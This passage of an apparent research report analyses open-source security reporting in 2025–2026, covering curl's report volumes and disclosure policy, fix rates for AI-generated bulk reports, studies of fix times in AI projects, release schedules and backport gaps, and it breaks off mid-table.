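Better AI models, and more people using them, are a likelier cause of the improvement in curl's reports than the end of its bounty. Stenberg suspected that the reward explained much of the false reporting, and the fall in February is consistent with that. But according to HackerOne's figures, the number of reports stayed flat or fell slightly at Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, while curl's rose sharply, so a bounty alone does not cause a sharp rise. When Stenberg asked other maintainers in April,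 people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Django and Ruby, said they too were now receiving many reports of better quality, though they had not all ended a bounty at the same time.

Good reports also create more work than bad ones. In 2025, curl's team confirmed fewer than 5 flaws per 100 reports. The volume doubled in 2026 and the confirmed share was 15%, so for every 100 reports in 2025 there would be 200 in 2026, with 30 flaws that each need a patch and an advisory. About 43% of the 2026 reports described an ordinary bug, which adds about 86 problems to fix. More than 80 reports would still describe neither a flaw nor a bug. By the time of Stenberg's post about the November batch, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

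In July 2026 the curl team refused all vulnerability reports for a month. The rules for organisations that assign CVEs require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours, and the team accepted the small risk of breaking them. Nobody needed an emergency CVE, and paying customers still had support, as Stenberg recounts in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). The maintainers rested and caught up on features and documentation. Stenberg could not say whether attackers had gained anything, though he doubted it. Other security teams he belongs to kept receiving reports. In the first week after reopening, the curl team received seven reports and confirmed one, according to his weekly email of August 8, 2026. That was about the same daily rate as in May, so reports had not simply piled up during the pause.

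Ignoring reports permanently would be much riskier. On September 15, an Anthropic researcher using the company's scanner reported a flaw that might let a malicious server run code on a machine uploading data to it. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it high, a rating it had given only two other flaws since 2021. The team then brought the next release forward by two weeks.

The same scanner produced the 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November, after a curl maintainer had signed the project up for regular scans. The team confirmed 5 of them, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that 3 were not bugs. Following the advice in the last report would have introduced the weakness it described. Most of the reports thus identified real bugs but wrongly called them vulnerabilities, and the team still had to assess each one. The team had also begun to reject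 claims that depended on very unlikely combinations of options, so the 11% confirmed share is not strictly comparable with earlier figures.

curl's team could no longer keep up with security reports, so since October 26, 2026, it has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity publicly, as GitHub issues. Only flaws it considers high or critical stay private. Stenberg concedes that this does not reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time, but he hopes more people will help assess reports and check fixes. He regards the severity limit as the safeguard. The change ended private disclosure for most flaws, although maintainers surveyed by Ayala and colleagues in 2024 rated such disclosure among the greatest benefits of bounty programmes.

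The new policy also affects how researchers should read curl's records. The details of a minor flaw now become public before the fixed release, perhaps by several weeks, so the disclosure-to-patch lag is positive. But the team still sends the entry to the CVE database on release day, so anyone who calculates the lag from the database will get zero.

### How many reports lead to a fix

Lbath and colleagues compared what happens to reports across many projects. They first rated how independently AI systems can find, confirm and fix flaws, and how often the results are correct. AI agents searched and scored a collection of more than 50,000 sources, and two of the researchers then checked each of the 128 dated steps in the resulting record of progress. The team then looked for the effects in public data, including about 304,000 CVE records published since 2018, a sample of 1,417 coordinated disclosures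 and reporting programmes' own published figures.

Those programme figures give the share of reports that maintainers had fixed. Lbath and colleagues grouped the reports by how the finder reaches the maintainers. Bulk reports are sent in large numbers to outside maintainers, while curated reports come from a programme that selects and checks a small number. OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source projects, is a separate category because its results go straight into the maintainers' normal workflow.

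| Programme | Route | Date or period | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Built into workflow | 2021 | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Google Project Zero | Curated | 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Curated | October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Curated | February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, automated kernel testing, within 90 days | Bulk | 2019 to 2023 | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
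| Patch the Planet, run by the security firm Trail of Bits | Bulk | November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | Bulk | November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW, an AI system, on HackerOne | Bulk | June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 5 to 26% of bulk reports and 58 to 94% of reports from the curated programmes and OSS-Fuzz. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports, so the route alone cannot account for the gap. Age could matter a great deal. Project Zero's reports were all at least weeks old, and many were years old, when Google counted the fixes in February 2022, but maintainers may have received many of Anthropic's reports only shortly before the November count.

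Comparing OSS-Fuzz with syzbot is somewhat fairer, because both figures cover fixes within 90 days. But syzbot tests only the Linux kernel, while OSS-Fuzz covers many projects that chose to take part. Both programmes predate the use of language models to find bugs, so maintainers were already leaving most bulk reports unfixed before then.

False reports probably explain only some of the low shares. The organisations that received XBOW's reports judged 72% of the 886 closed ones genuine, but had fixed only 12% of the full set. A claim can also be accurate without describing a vulnerability. According to Stenberg's weekly email of June 12, 2026, an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl that month and produced 22 issues, one of which the team was treating as a confirmed vulnerability. Maintainers may reasonably put most of such a list behind other work.

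Anthropic's two rows suggest that checking helps, because maintainers had fixed a share five times as high when an outside firm had reviewed the reports first. Here too, the reports may have differed in age and severity. Maintainers may also fix more reports when they have agreed to receive them. By the time Stenberg wrote about Anthropic's November batch, curl's maintainers had dealt with 30 of its 41 real problems, a much higher share than in either Anthropic row. The curl team had asked for the scan, and its reviewers are unusually well practised.

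VulnCheck counted fewer of Anthropic's reports as fixed than Lbath and colleagues did. It found 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). These add up to 5,083, almost the same as the 5,087 in Lbath and colleagues' two rows, of which they count 629 as fixed. The two counts therefore probably cover the same reports but differ in which ones they classify as fixed. Most of the reports remained open on either count, with about 4% fixed according to VulnCheck and 12% according to Lbath and colleagues.

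Lbath and colleagues conclude that finding flaws may no longer be what limits defenders. They advise people who use AI tools to send only confirmed reports, each with a proposed fix. They also want funders to pay for review, patches and backports before paying for more discoveries. This advice follows from their figures, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested it. Two bounty programmes now require proof with every report, but neither has published measurements of the effect.

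Neither Lbath and colleagues' table nor Ayala and colleagues' surveys separated AI frameworks from other software. The projects that Stenberg named in April as receiving more and better reports did not include an AI framework, but he had heard only from people who happened to see his question. These sources therefore cannot show whether vLLM's reviewers, for example, have more reports per person than curl's. AI projects do have an additional source of reports in huntr, which still paid for flaws in AI software after curl had stopped paying for flaws in its own, so AI maintainers may see more of the money-driven reporting that ranked as the worst problem in the 2024 surveys.

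## How long fixes take, and whether AI projects are slower

Two studies from 2025 suggest that AI projects fix flaws much more slowly than other open-source projects, but much of the difference probably comes from which reports the researchers could see and which dates they used, rather than from how maintainers work. In one study, maintainers had fixed about half of the flaws in AI projects and almost all of those in other projects. In the other, flaws stayed in AI software for an average of 234 or 504 days, depending on the type of software, compared with 40 days in other software.

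### Fix rates on huntr

The larger study, *Poster* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025), is a short conference paper that analysed 6,427 public reports from huntr, a bounty platform that moved from general open-source software to AI in 2023. It included up to 100 recent reports from each AI project that appeared in huntr's public feed between September 30, 2023 and February 25, 2025. The other reports come from projects that appeared between September 2021 and September 2023. Maintainers had fixed 50.5% of the AI flaws that had a severity rating, compared with 99.7% of the non-AI flaws.

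The AI reports took 85.7 days to review on average. For comparison, Ayala and Garcia used review times from an earlier paper, *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2025). That paper covers 4,033 reports and gives separate figures for those with and without a CVE. The last column below combines the two sets.

| Time to review | AI reports | Earlier reports |
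|---|---|---|
| Within a day | 1.3% | 19.4% |
| One day to two weeks | 0.9% | 32.1% |
| Two weeks to a month | 1.1% | 13.2% |
| One to three months | 81.5% | 18.3% |
| Longer, or not stated | 15.4% | 17.0% |

More than half of the earlier reports were closed within two weeks, compared with about 2% of the AI reports. Ayala and Garcia also found in statistical tests that AI reports took longer.

They attribute the low fix rate to the complexity of writing patches for AI software, but their list of flaw types makes this doubtful. The most common type was path traversal, at 11.3%, followed by improper access control, denial of service, command injection and stored cross-site scripting. All five are ordinary weaknesses with well-known fixes. Some cases may still be hard to fix, but the types alone do not explain why maintainers would fix half of one group and nearly all of the other.

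### How publication rules can create a gap

Researchers who collect public reports miss those that a platform hasn't published. In the earlier paper, Ayala, Tung and Garcia write that unreviewed bounty reports generally stay undisclosed, and that nobody else can view a reported flaw until the maintainers provide a fix. If huntr followed that rule before 2023, nearly every public report from the period would describe a fixed flaw, even if maintainers had ignored many other reports.

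Suppose two groups of projects each receive 1,000 genuine reports and fix 500 of them. The first group uses a platform that publishes a report only after a fix, and the second uses one that publishes every report after 90 days. Although both groups behaved identically, a researcher would find that the first had fixed 100% of its public flaws and the second 50%. These figures are close to those Ayala and Garcia found.

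The AI review times fit this explanation. About four fifths of them fall between one and three months, very few reports were closed in the first month, and the average is close to 90 days. Maintainers working at their own pace would probably produce a wider spread, as they did in the earlier reports. Both papers describe collecting each report's date and disclosure date. The "review time" may therefore run from the private report to publication, which would make it a poor measure of when the maintainers reached a decision or released a fix. If a platform published reports automatically after 90 days, every ignored report would have a review time of about 90 days.

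Such a deadline is only a conjecture, because neither paper describes huntr's publication rules for the two periods. About 15% of the AI reports took longer than three months, so any deadline must have had exceptions.

The two groups differed in other ways too:

- The AI flaws were more severe. Ayala and Garcia found that 72.2% of them were rated high or critical, compared with 43.3% of the reports in the earlier paper.
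- Some of the AI reports were recent when Ayala and Garcia collected them, so maintainers had had less time to fix those flaws.
- At least a fifth of the reports in the earlier paper came from HackerOne, which has its own rules and attracts different projects.
- huntr paid more for AI flaws than it had for others, which may have brought each AI project more reports.

Severity probably affects the review times. Ayala, Tung and Garcia found that flaws with a CVE took longer to resolve than those without one, and asked 49 maintainers why. All but three recognised the pattern. Nineteen said flaws with CVEs were more complex or severe, 17 mentioned the formal process, and 16 mentioned public scrutiny or a lack of resources. A group with more severe flaws could therefore take longer to resolve them even if its maintainers worked just as fast.

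huntr's administrators can also validate a report without the maintainers. The unfixed half may include flaws that maintainers never read about, and others that they considered intended behaviour, as Anyscale did with Ray's missing authentication. Some of the remaining gap could come from a difference in threat models.

Half of the rated flaws in AI projects had no fix when Ayala and Garcia collected the reports, and anyone could read about them. That puts users at risk whether or not older projects would have done better under the same rules. Maintainers fixed a higher share of the rated flaws than in any of the bulk programmes that Lbath and colleagues counted, but a lower share than in any of the curated programmes.

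### Exposure windows in 50 advisories

Gomez-Rangel and colleagues used advisories that AI projects had published on GitHub by June 2025. Their "time to fix" actually measures the exposure window, from the first vulnerable release to the first fixed one.

| | Applications | Inference frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed flaws | 17 | 28 |
| Mean window, in days | 234 | 504 |
| Median window, in days | 41 | 398.5 |
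| Longest window, in days | 819 | 2,340 |
| Flaws dated to the project's first release | 5 | 14 |

The study reports 29 fixed flaws in inference frameworks, but its mean and median are consistent only with 28. The researchers excluded one flaw in the application Onyx because the fixed release appeared to be 107 days older than the vulnerable one. They suspect inconsistent version labels or backdated records.

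The means depend heavily on a few flaws. The median window for application flaws was 41 days, but the mean was almost six times as long. Among the inference frameworks, llama.cpp and vLLM both date from 2023, so none of their flaws could have lasted much more than two years by June 2025. The 2,340-day window must therefore belong to Amazon's SageMaker library for Python, first released in December 2017. Leaving out that flaw lowers the frameworks' mean from 504 to about 436 days. The sample contains one more SageMaker flaw, and if its window is similarly long, the mean for llama.cpp and vLLM is even lower.

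SageMaker is also an odd choice for a study of inference frameworks that people run locally, since it is a toolkit for using Amazon's cloud service. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues included it because many applications in their sample use it.

Some windows may also be too long because of how the researchers dated their start. Many advisories say only that all versions before the fixed one are vulnerable, and in those cases the researchers assumed that the flaw had been present since the project's first public release. This affected 14 of the 28 fixed flaws in inference frameworks and 5 of the 17 in applications. If vLLM's developers had added a faulty feature in January 2025 and fixed it in February, but the advisory gave no starting version, the researchers would have counted a window of about 20 months. The stated figures are therefore upper limits for half of the inference-framework flaws.

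Gomez-Rangel and colleagues suggest that inference frameworks took longer because code that runs close to the hardware is hard to patch. This may be true of individual bugs, but inference frameworks also had a larger share of flaws dated to the first release, which would lengthen their windows even if patches took no longer to write.

Gomez-Rangel and colleagues take the 40-day figure for other open-source projects from another study. They describe it as an average patch delay of 40.46 days across pairs of a CVE and a branch, which is a separate line of a project's code. That study apparently measured how long a fix took to reach each branch once people knew about the flaw. The 504-day figure measures how long flaws stayed in the code, so the two figures measure different things.

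Gomez-Rangel and colleagues also cite averages of about two years for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and about seven years for OpenSSL. They took these averages from the earlier study whose dating method they followed, so the interval is probably closer to an exposure window. By this comparison, flaws last about five times as long in OpenSSL as in the inference frameworks. Exposure windows favour younger software, so this comparison is no fairer to OpenSSL than the 40-day comparison is to vLLM. AI projects can therefore look slow or fast in the same study, depending on the baseline.

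Maintainers had fixed 46 of its 50 flaws (92%), compared with 50.5% in Ayala and Garcia's sample from huntr. Both samples consist of AI software, and most of their flaws date from the same few years. The most likely reason for the difference is the source of the records. Maintainers usually publish a GitHub advisory to tell users which version to install, so they have a reason to wait until a fixed version exists, whereas a bounty platform can publish a report without their help.

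Even the number of unpatched flaws is uncertain. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues list four, but elsewhere they describe one of these, a leak of access tokens in AnythingLLM, as patched. They also warn that maintainers may have fixed some of the four without updating the advisories. The other three are the vLLM flaw that the maintainers chose not to patch, a database flaw in RAGFlow (an application for searching documents with a model), and a way to overload AnythingLLM without logging in. Each could be difficult to fix properly. For example, RAGFlow's developers might have had to rewrite how the program builds its database queries, and limits on requests to AnythingLLM could have blocked legitimate users.

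### Response times in older programmes

Two longer-running records measure time from the private report, which makes them better baselines for time to fix. One comes from the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme of the security company Trend Micro that gives suppliers 120 days to fix a flaw. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its 14,738 advisories, spread across the quarters of release. For flaws that suppliers had fixed, the median time from the report to the advisory's release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

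These medians are just below the deadline, which suggests that many suppliers work towards it. The most recent quarter had a median of 148 days, but it covered only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws. That is too little data to show that suppliers have fallen behind, although a slowdown would fit the rise in reports during 2026.

In the other record, Chrome's, Google's developers took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders in 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. They fixed flaws whose reports credited an AI system in a median of 16 to 26 days. The type of report may therefore affect fix times as much as the team that receives it. Chrome has far more money and staff than most open-source projects, old or new, so its fix times are a poor guide to what users can expect elsewhere.

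The AI reports on huntr do not look unusually slow compared with these two records. Their 85.7-day average is about twice Chrome's recent median and somewhat shorter than the Zero Day Initiative's. A mean and a median are not strictly comparable, and the huntr figure includes unfixed reports. But Chrome and the Zero Day Initiative already differ by more than 50 days for reasons unrelated to AI.

The Zero Day Initiative also handles flaws in AI software. Its *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) concerns MLflow, a tool developers use to record and manage machine-learning experiments. An attacker who sent a crafted file path could run code on the server without logging in. The programme reported the flaw on July 31, 2025, and published it with news of a fix on February 13, 2026, 197 days later and well past the usual deadline.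 The fix may have been ready earlier, and one case is not enough to judge AI projects in general. It does show that researchers could find flaws in AI and other software handled by the same programme, under the same deadline.

### Flaws published before a fix

Users are most directly at risk when a flaw becomes public before a patch is available, meaning that the disclosure-to-patch lag is positive. This happened in October 2026 with LMCache, a tool that speeds up inference servers such as vLLM by storing and reusing parts of their earlier work.

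LMCache can run as a separate server that several copies of vLLM share. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), this server did not check who sent it messages and unpacked some of them with pickle, so a single crafted message could run commands on the machine. By default, only programs on the same machine could connect, but the project's example for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, opened the server to every network interface. The official container images also ran LMCache with full administrator rights.

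The security company JFrog published the flaw on October 7, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10 for exposed servers. The flaw affected every version since 0.3.9, released a year earlier, and the test versions of the next release. JFrog could only advise users to keep the server on one machine or on a trusted network.

LMCache announced on its blog that version 0.5.6 fixed the flaw. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), which reproduces a GitHub advisory of October 16, lists that version as available, so the patch came at most nine days after disclosure. The maintainers replaced pickle with a format that accepts only a fixed list of data types, restricted the example to local connections and stopped running the containers with administrator rights. These changes removed the cause of the flaw and limited the damage from similar mistakes.

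LMCache's three intervals give very different impressions of the project. The exposure window was about a year, while the lag was just over a week. The time to fix depends on when JFrog first contacted the maintainers. If that was the day of publication, they responded within nine days, which is very fast. If JFrog had already given them 90 days by then, they took up to 99 days and missed the deadline.

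A day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user publicly opened six other security reports about LMCache. The user alleged, among other things, that outsiders could read other customers' cached data. The maintainers had not confirmed any of the reports when The Hacker News wrote about the case. Public reports like these give maintainers no private period to prepare a fix, so the lag starts immediately.

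Flaws in other AI projects have also become public before a fix was available. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in LMDeploy, a toolkit for compressing and serving language models. The software always trusted code that came with a downloaded model, without asking the user. No patch was publicly available when the entry appeared on June 10, 2026. A flaw in LMCache had become public six days earlier, and OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026), last changed in October, lists 0.5.5 as the version that fixes it. That flaw was much less serious, with a severity of 1.1 out of 10, and would have justified little urgency.

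These cases contradict an assumption in the exposure-window study. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues ignored publication dates partly because they believed that an advisory always appears after the patch. Maintainers normally publish their own advisories after the patch, but an outside company or another CVE-issuing organisation may publish one before it. A study based on maintainers' own advisories will therefore tend to miss the cases that matter most to users.

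Positive lags also occur outside AI. Ayala, Tung and Garcia examined 250 GitHub advisories with CVEs from open-source software. Of the 118 advisories that included a working demonstration of the flaw, 21 had a demonstration posted in a public discussion before the advisory appeared. The affected projects remained vulnerable for 368 days on average, and at worst for more than four and a half years. curl's team now accepts positive lags for minor flaws as a matter of policy. LMCache's lag was short by comparison, but its flaw was far more dangerous than those curl's developers discuss openly.

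By contrast, vLLM's maintainers had already fixed a related flaw, in which a malformed request could crash a vLLM server that used LMCache's shared mode. The fix came in version 0.30.0 on September 22, about two weeks before JFrog published the more serious flaw in LMCache. Users can therefore get quite different protection in the same month from two AI frameworks that often run together.

### A comparison that could settle the question

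To find out whether maintainers of AI projects are slower, researchers would have to compare how they and maintainers of older projects handled reports received in the same period, through the same channel and under the same deadline. The Zero Day Initiative's records are a good place to start, because the programme publishes the date of each report and each release. Lbath and colleagues did not divide their sample by type of software, but a researcher could pick out the open-source AI projects and pair each flaw with one of similar type and severity in an older open-source project, reported in the same quarter.

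Published advisories would still leave out reports that maintainers had ignored or rejected. Researchers would need private records from GitHub, HackerOne or huntr to study these, with names removed if necessary. The records should give separate dates for the report, the decision, the fixed release and publication, so that it is clear which interval a "review time" covers. They should also show why a report ended without a fix, to distinguish maintainers who explained that the behaviour was intended from those who never answered.

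Any calculation of fix times has to include the flaws that remain open. Suppose one project fixes five of its ten flaws in 20 days and never fixes the others, while a second project fixes all ten in 40 days. An average of only the fixed flaws makes the first project look twice as fast, even though it fixed 50% of its flaws within 90 days and the second fixed 100%. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients still alive at the end of a study, can combine speed and the share of flaws fixed. It treats a flaw still open after 200 days as one that takes at least 200 days to fix.

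Such a study would need many more flaws than Gomez-Rangel and colleagues had. If older projects fixed 75% of flaws within 90 days and AI projects fixed 60%, researchers would need about 150 independent flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because the same few people handle all the flaws in a project, so those flaws are not independent. Researchers would therefore learn less about AI frameworks in general from 18 vLLM advisories than from one advisory from each of 18 projects.

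Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a fixed flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the problem. A team that quickly releases an incomplete patch should not receive the same credit as one that takes a week longer and solves the problem.

Some fixed flaws never appear in the public records. Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, searched the code histories of TensorFlow, PyTorch and three other Python libraries up to September 2021. They identified 596 flaws but found only 36 CVEs, all for TensorFlow, so a study based on CVEs would have left out the other four libraries. Their definition was broad, and many of the memory leaks and divisions by zero they counted may have been ordinary bugs. They also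 measured the effort of each fix by the number of changed lines and did not calculate how many days it took. But a similar search could show whether AI developers or developers of older projects are more likely to fix flaws without reporting them publicly. Such a difference would distort any comparison of advisories.

Finally, researchers should compare AI projects with older ones both before and after matching them for paid staff. If AI projects were slower overall but as fast as older projects with similar staffing, the gap would come from funding, and funders could narrow it by paying for reviewers. If well-funded AI projects were still slower than well-funded older ones, their priorities or the software itself would be more likely causes.

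## Release schedules, supported versions and backports

The time to fix a flaw depends partly on how often a project publishes releases. If finished patches wait for the next scheduled release, the average wait is half the interval between releases, or one week for a project that releases every two weeks and about six and a half weeks for one that releases every quarter. Maintainers can shorten the wait by publishing an extra release for an urgent flaw.

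A feature release adds functions and may change existing ones, while a patch release only corrects an earlier feature release. A feature release and its patch releases form a release line, such as 1.84.0, 1.84.1 and 1.84.2. If the maintainers patch only the newest line, people on older lines have to accept new features to get a security fix, unless someone makes a backport, which is a copy of the fix adapted to the older line.

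### What arrives with a fix

vLLM's maintainers have released a new version every two weeks since November 2025. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, describes how they do it. On a Monday, the release manager picks the recent version of the main code with the best test results and starts a separate branch from it. Until Wednesday the maintainers copy requested fixes into the branch, and after that only fixes for problems in the release candidate itself. Each candidate has to pass tests of correctness, speed and the accuracy of the models' answers. If none passes, the release is late.

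One reason for the short interval is that a fix written a few days earlier usually fits the release branch without much work. But each release also includes many other changes. Developers merged 1,918 changes into vLLM in June 2026, and at that rate a two-week release contains about 900. In May the maintainers had to issue two emergency patches within days of releasing version 0.20.0. One problem broke a model on a particular type of Nvidia hardware, and the other severely slowed a different model. The maintainers have since added nightly tests of 17 combinations of model and hardware, which Luu says would have caught both problems. But vLLM supports more than 1,000 model designs and 600 types of accelerator.

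Updates can also change behaviour that users rely on. Version 1.94.0 of the gateway LiteLLM began applying users' personal spending limits to keys belonging to a team. LiteLLM's *v1.95.0* notes show that the next feature release reversed this and removed the setting that let administrators opt out. PyTorch 2.11 dropped support for Nvidia's Volta chips from two of its ready-made builds, according to *pypi torch 2.11.0*. Owners of those chips could switch to a build for an older version of Nvidia's software or compile PyTorch themselves.

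Such experiences make people cautious about updating. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports a survey of 308 people who work on software security, in which the most common reason for postponing a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). The head of ActiveState, which co-sponsored the survey, wrote the article as a guest post. The survey covered software in general, so it does not show whether users of AI frameworks are more cautious than others.

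### Support periods compared

LiteLLM's maintainers publish a stable release every week. LiteLLM's *Release Cycle* sets a code freeze on Monday, a release candidate on Tuesday and promotion to stable a week later. An ordinary fix therefore takes 8 to 15 days to reach a stable release, depending on how long before the next freeze a developer finishes it. The maintainers can put an urgent fix into a patch release sooner.

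PyTorch's feature releases have become more frequent. Its version history shows one about every 13 weeks between July 2024 and January 2026. Version 2.10.0 came out on January 21, 2026, and PyTorch (2026) planned 2.14 for September 2, an average of one release every eight weeks.

The table compares these projects with four older ones. Django is a Python framework for building websites, and Debian is a Linux distribution whose developers package and maintain thousands of programs written by other people.

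| Project | Feature releases a year | Security fixes for older lines |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | About 26 (schedule of July 2026) | Emergency patches soon after a release (May 2026) |
| PyTorch | 5 from January to September 2026, the last as planned | Optional patch releases (2023–24 schedule) |
| LiteLLM | About 52 (schedule of November 2026) | Four newest lines, so about four weeks each (from June 2026) |
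| Linux kernel | 5 or 6 | Long-term lines: two years, sometimes extended (since 2023) |
| OpenSSL | 2 | Long-term lines: five years (version 3.5, April 2025 to April 2030) |
| Django | 1 or 2 | Long-term lines: three years (version 5.2, April 2025 to April 2028) |
| Debian stable | One about every two years | Five years, the last two from a separate team (version 13, August 2025 to June 2030) |

The patch entry for PyTorch comes from an older copy of PyTorch's *RELEASE.md*, which Debian distributes.

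A fast release schedule does not rule out long support. The kernel's developers publish feature releases nearly as often as PyTorch's, but they choose only about one a year for long-term maintenance. If a project supported every release for the same length of time, the number of release lines to maintain would be the support period divided by the interval between releases. Supporting every vLLM release for two years would mean maintaining 52 lines at once.

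Maintaining even a few long-term release lines takes a lot of work. The Linux kernel's developers used to maintain some of these lines for six years, but in 2023 they decided to return to two. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) cites a ZDNet headline from the time that attributed the cut to strain on maintenance.

### How LiteLLM came to patch several lines

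Until May 2026, LiteLLM's version numbering made it hard to publish urgent fixes on PyPI. Each weekly release used the next patch number, so 1.83.3 followed 1.83.2 even if it contained new features. According to *LiteLLM release versioning is changing* (Jiang, 2026), the maintainers could publish an extra fix as a Docker image, a ready-to-run package, under a name such as "v1.83.3-stable.patch.1". PyPI does not accept names in that form, so people who installed LiteLLM from there had no equivalent release, although many of them ran the same code.

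From version 1.84.0, LiteLLM's weekly releases increase the middle number, leaving the last number free for fixes. The maintainers then decided to actively support only the four newest stable lines from June 29, 2026, according to LiteLLM's *Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot* (2026). They had already made occasional fixes to older releases before that date.

A flaw with the maximum severity of 10 out of 10 let outsiders read files on a LiteLLM server without logging in. A record that OffSeq published on December 6 lists a fixed version in each of four release lines, from 1.103 to 1.106. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) show that the developers were already publishing test builds of 1.114 by December 4. The fixes therefore probably came out when 1.103 to 1.106 were the four newest lines, some weeks before the maintainers disclosed the flaw.

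In the week of November 2, LiteLLM's maintainers also paused the four-line policy and began a one-month trial of version 1.108 as a long-term line. LiteLLM's *release notes* list patches for 1.108 alongside others for 1.106, 1.109 and 1.110. By then the long-term line had reached 1.108.14, so users who wanted to avoid frequent changes still had many updates to consider, though they were smaller.

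### Making a backport

A team that supports several lines usually keeps a branch of the code for each, patches the branches and publishes corrected versions from them, as *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022) describes. The work on one fix has five steps:

1. The maintainers find out which supported lines contain the flaw. A line may predate the faulty code, or contain the same mistake in a different form.
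2. They locate the place in the older code where the fix belongs. The function may have a different name or be in another file.
3. They adapt the fix. If it calls a function that the older line lacks, they have to copy that function too or solve the problem another way.
4. They test the result, to see both that the attack fails and that everything else still works.
5. They build and publish a patch release for each line, and list every fixed version in the advisory.

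*Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux kernel patch that was difficult to adapt to an older version. The patch added a setting to a data structure that the code already passed from one function to the next. GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, had an older kernel without that structure, so the backport had to pass the setting separately through a chain of four functions. None of the five automated tools tested made this adaptation successfully.

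Yang and colleagues collected 1,234 backports and sorted them by difficulty. The easiest patches fit the old code unchanged, others need only a new position in the file or different function and variable names, and the hardest need changes to their logic. The best tool's success rate fell from 85.2% in the easiest group to 24.0% in the hardest. A tool's patch counted as a success if it matched the developers' patch, a test that can undervalue correct patches written differently. For 45 cases, they also ran the patched code. PortGPT succeeded in 80% of these on each measure, but the measures disagreed about two cases, so comparing the text of patches can't replace running them.

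At least one system in these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models would probably solve more of the hard cases. But even with newer models, each new change to the main code can make the next backport harder. At June's rate, a six-month-old vLLM release line would lack more than 11,000 changes. vLLM's maintainers left the V0 flaw unfixed even in a current release, partly because the fix would have been invasive.

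### Backport gaps

Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw in the main code but never copy the fix to a release that people still use. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca, calls this a backport gap. He says in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, an interview with Bressers (2026), that the maintainers usually know they have fixed a security flaw. The description of the change often contains the advisory number, which is how he found the most serious cases. Attackers can search for the same numbers and learn from the code change what was wrong.

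Nisimi blames the amount of manual work. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and small teams concentrate on features. Some projects have a label that should trigger an automatic backport, but nobody applies it, or the automation fails. He puts the number of his findings "in the thousands".

That number is hard to interpret without knowing how long each gap lasted. Nisimi looks for fixes that are missing from the latest release, but every new fix is missing until the next release. In vLLM, this normally takes up to two weeks, even when the maintainers do everything right. Attackers can use a gap of that length, but it is a smaller problem than a fix that never arrives, which they can also use.

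*Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures gaps in backporting more systematically, in a different kind of file. Workflow files contain the instructions for GitHub Actions, a service that tests and builds software automatically. Ma, Shi and colleagues ran a security scanner on 1.9 million changes to these files and found 69,865 that removed a weakness without adding one. They then checked whether the same weakness remained on the release branches of the 24,238 projects involved.

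| State of the release branch | Branches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness still present | 224,392 | 47.3% |
| Weakness gone | 78,907 | 16.6% |
| No such workflow file | 171,191 | 36.1% |

The weakness remained in 74% of the branches that had the file. Many of the repaired branches had probably received the fix by accident, when developers merged a batch of newer code. Ma and colleagues identified only 19,476 backports that were plausibly deliberate, about 6% of the branches with the file, and half of these backports took more than 243 days.

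Abandoned branches, which nobody expects to be fixed, are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Ma and colleagues looked separately at branches changed in the previous six months, in a random sample of 600, and found the weakness in 46.5%, almost the same share as overall. Recent activity does not prove that the maintainers promised support, but it suggests that a branch has not been abandoned.

All the gaps were in 29.6% of projects, which averaged 31 affected branches each, and one project had 2,971. No team is likely to support thousands of versions, so the share of projects is a better guide than the share of branches to how many maintainers have the problem. Ma and colleagues also studied build instructions, not the programs themselves, and maintainers may take more care with a flaw that outsiders can attack directly.

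### Langflow's missing fix

Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, had a backport gap in the spring of 2026 while attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-33017. This flaw let outsiders run code on a Langflow server without logging in, and the maintainers rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the advisory |
|---|---|---|
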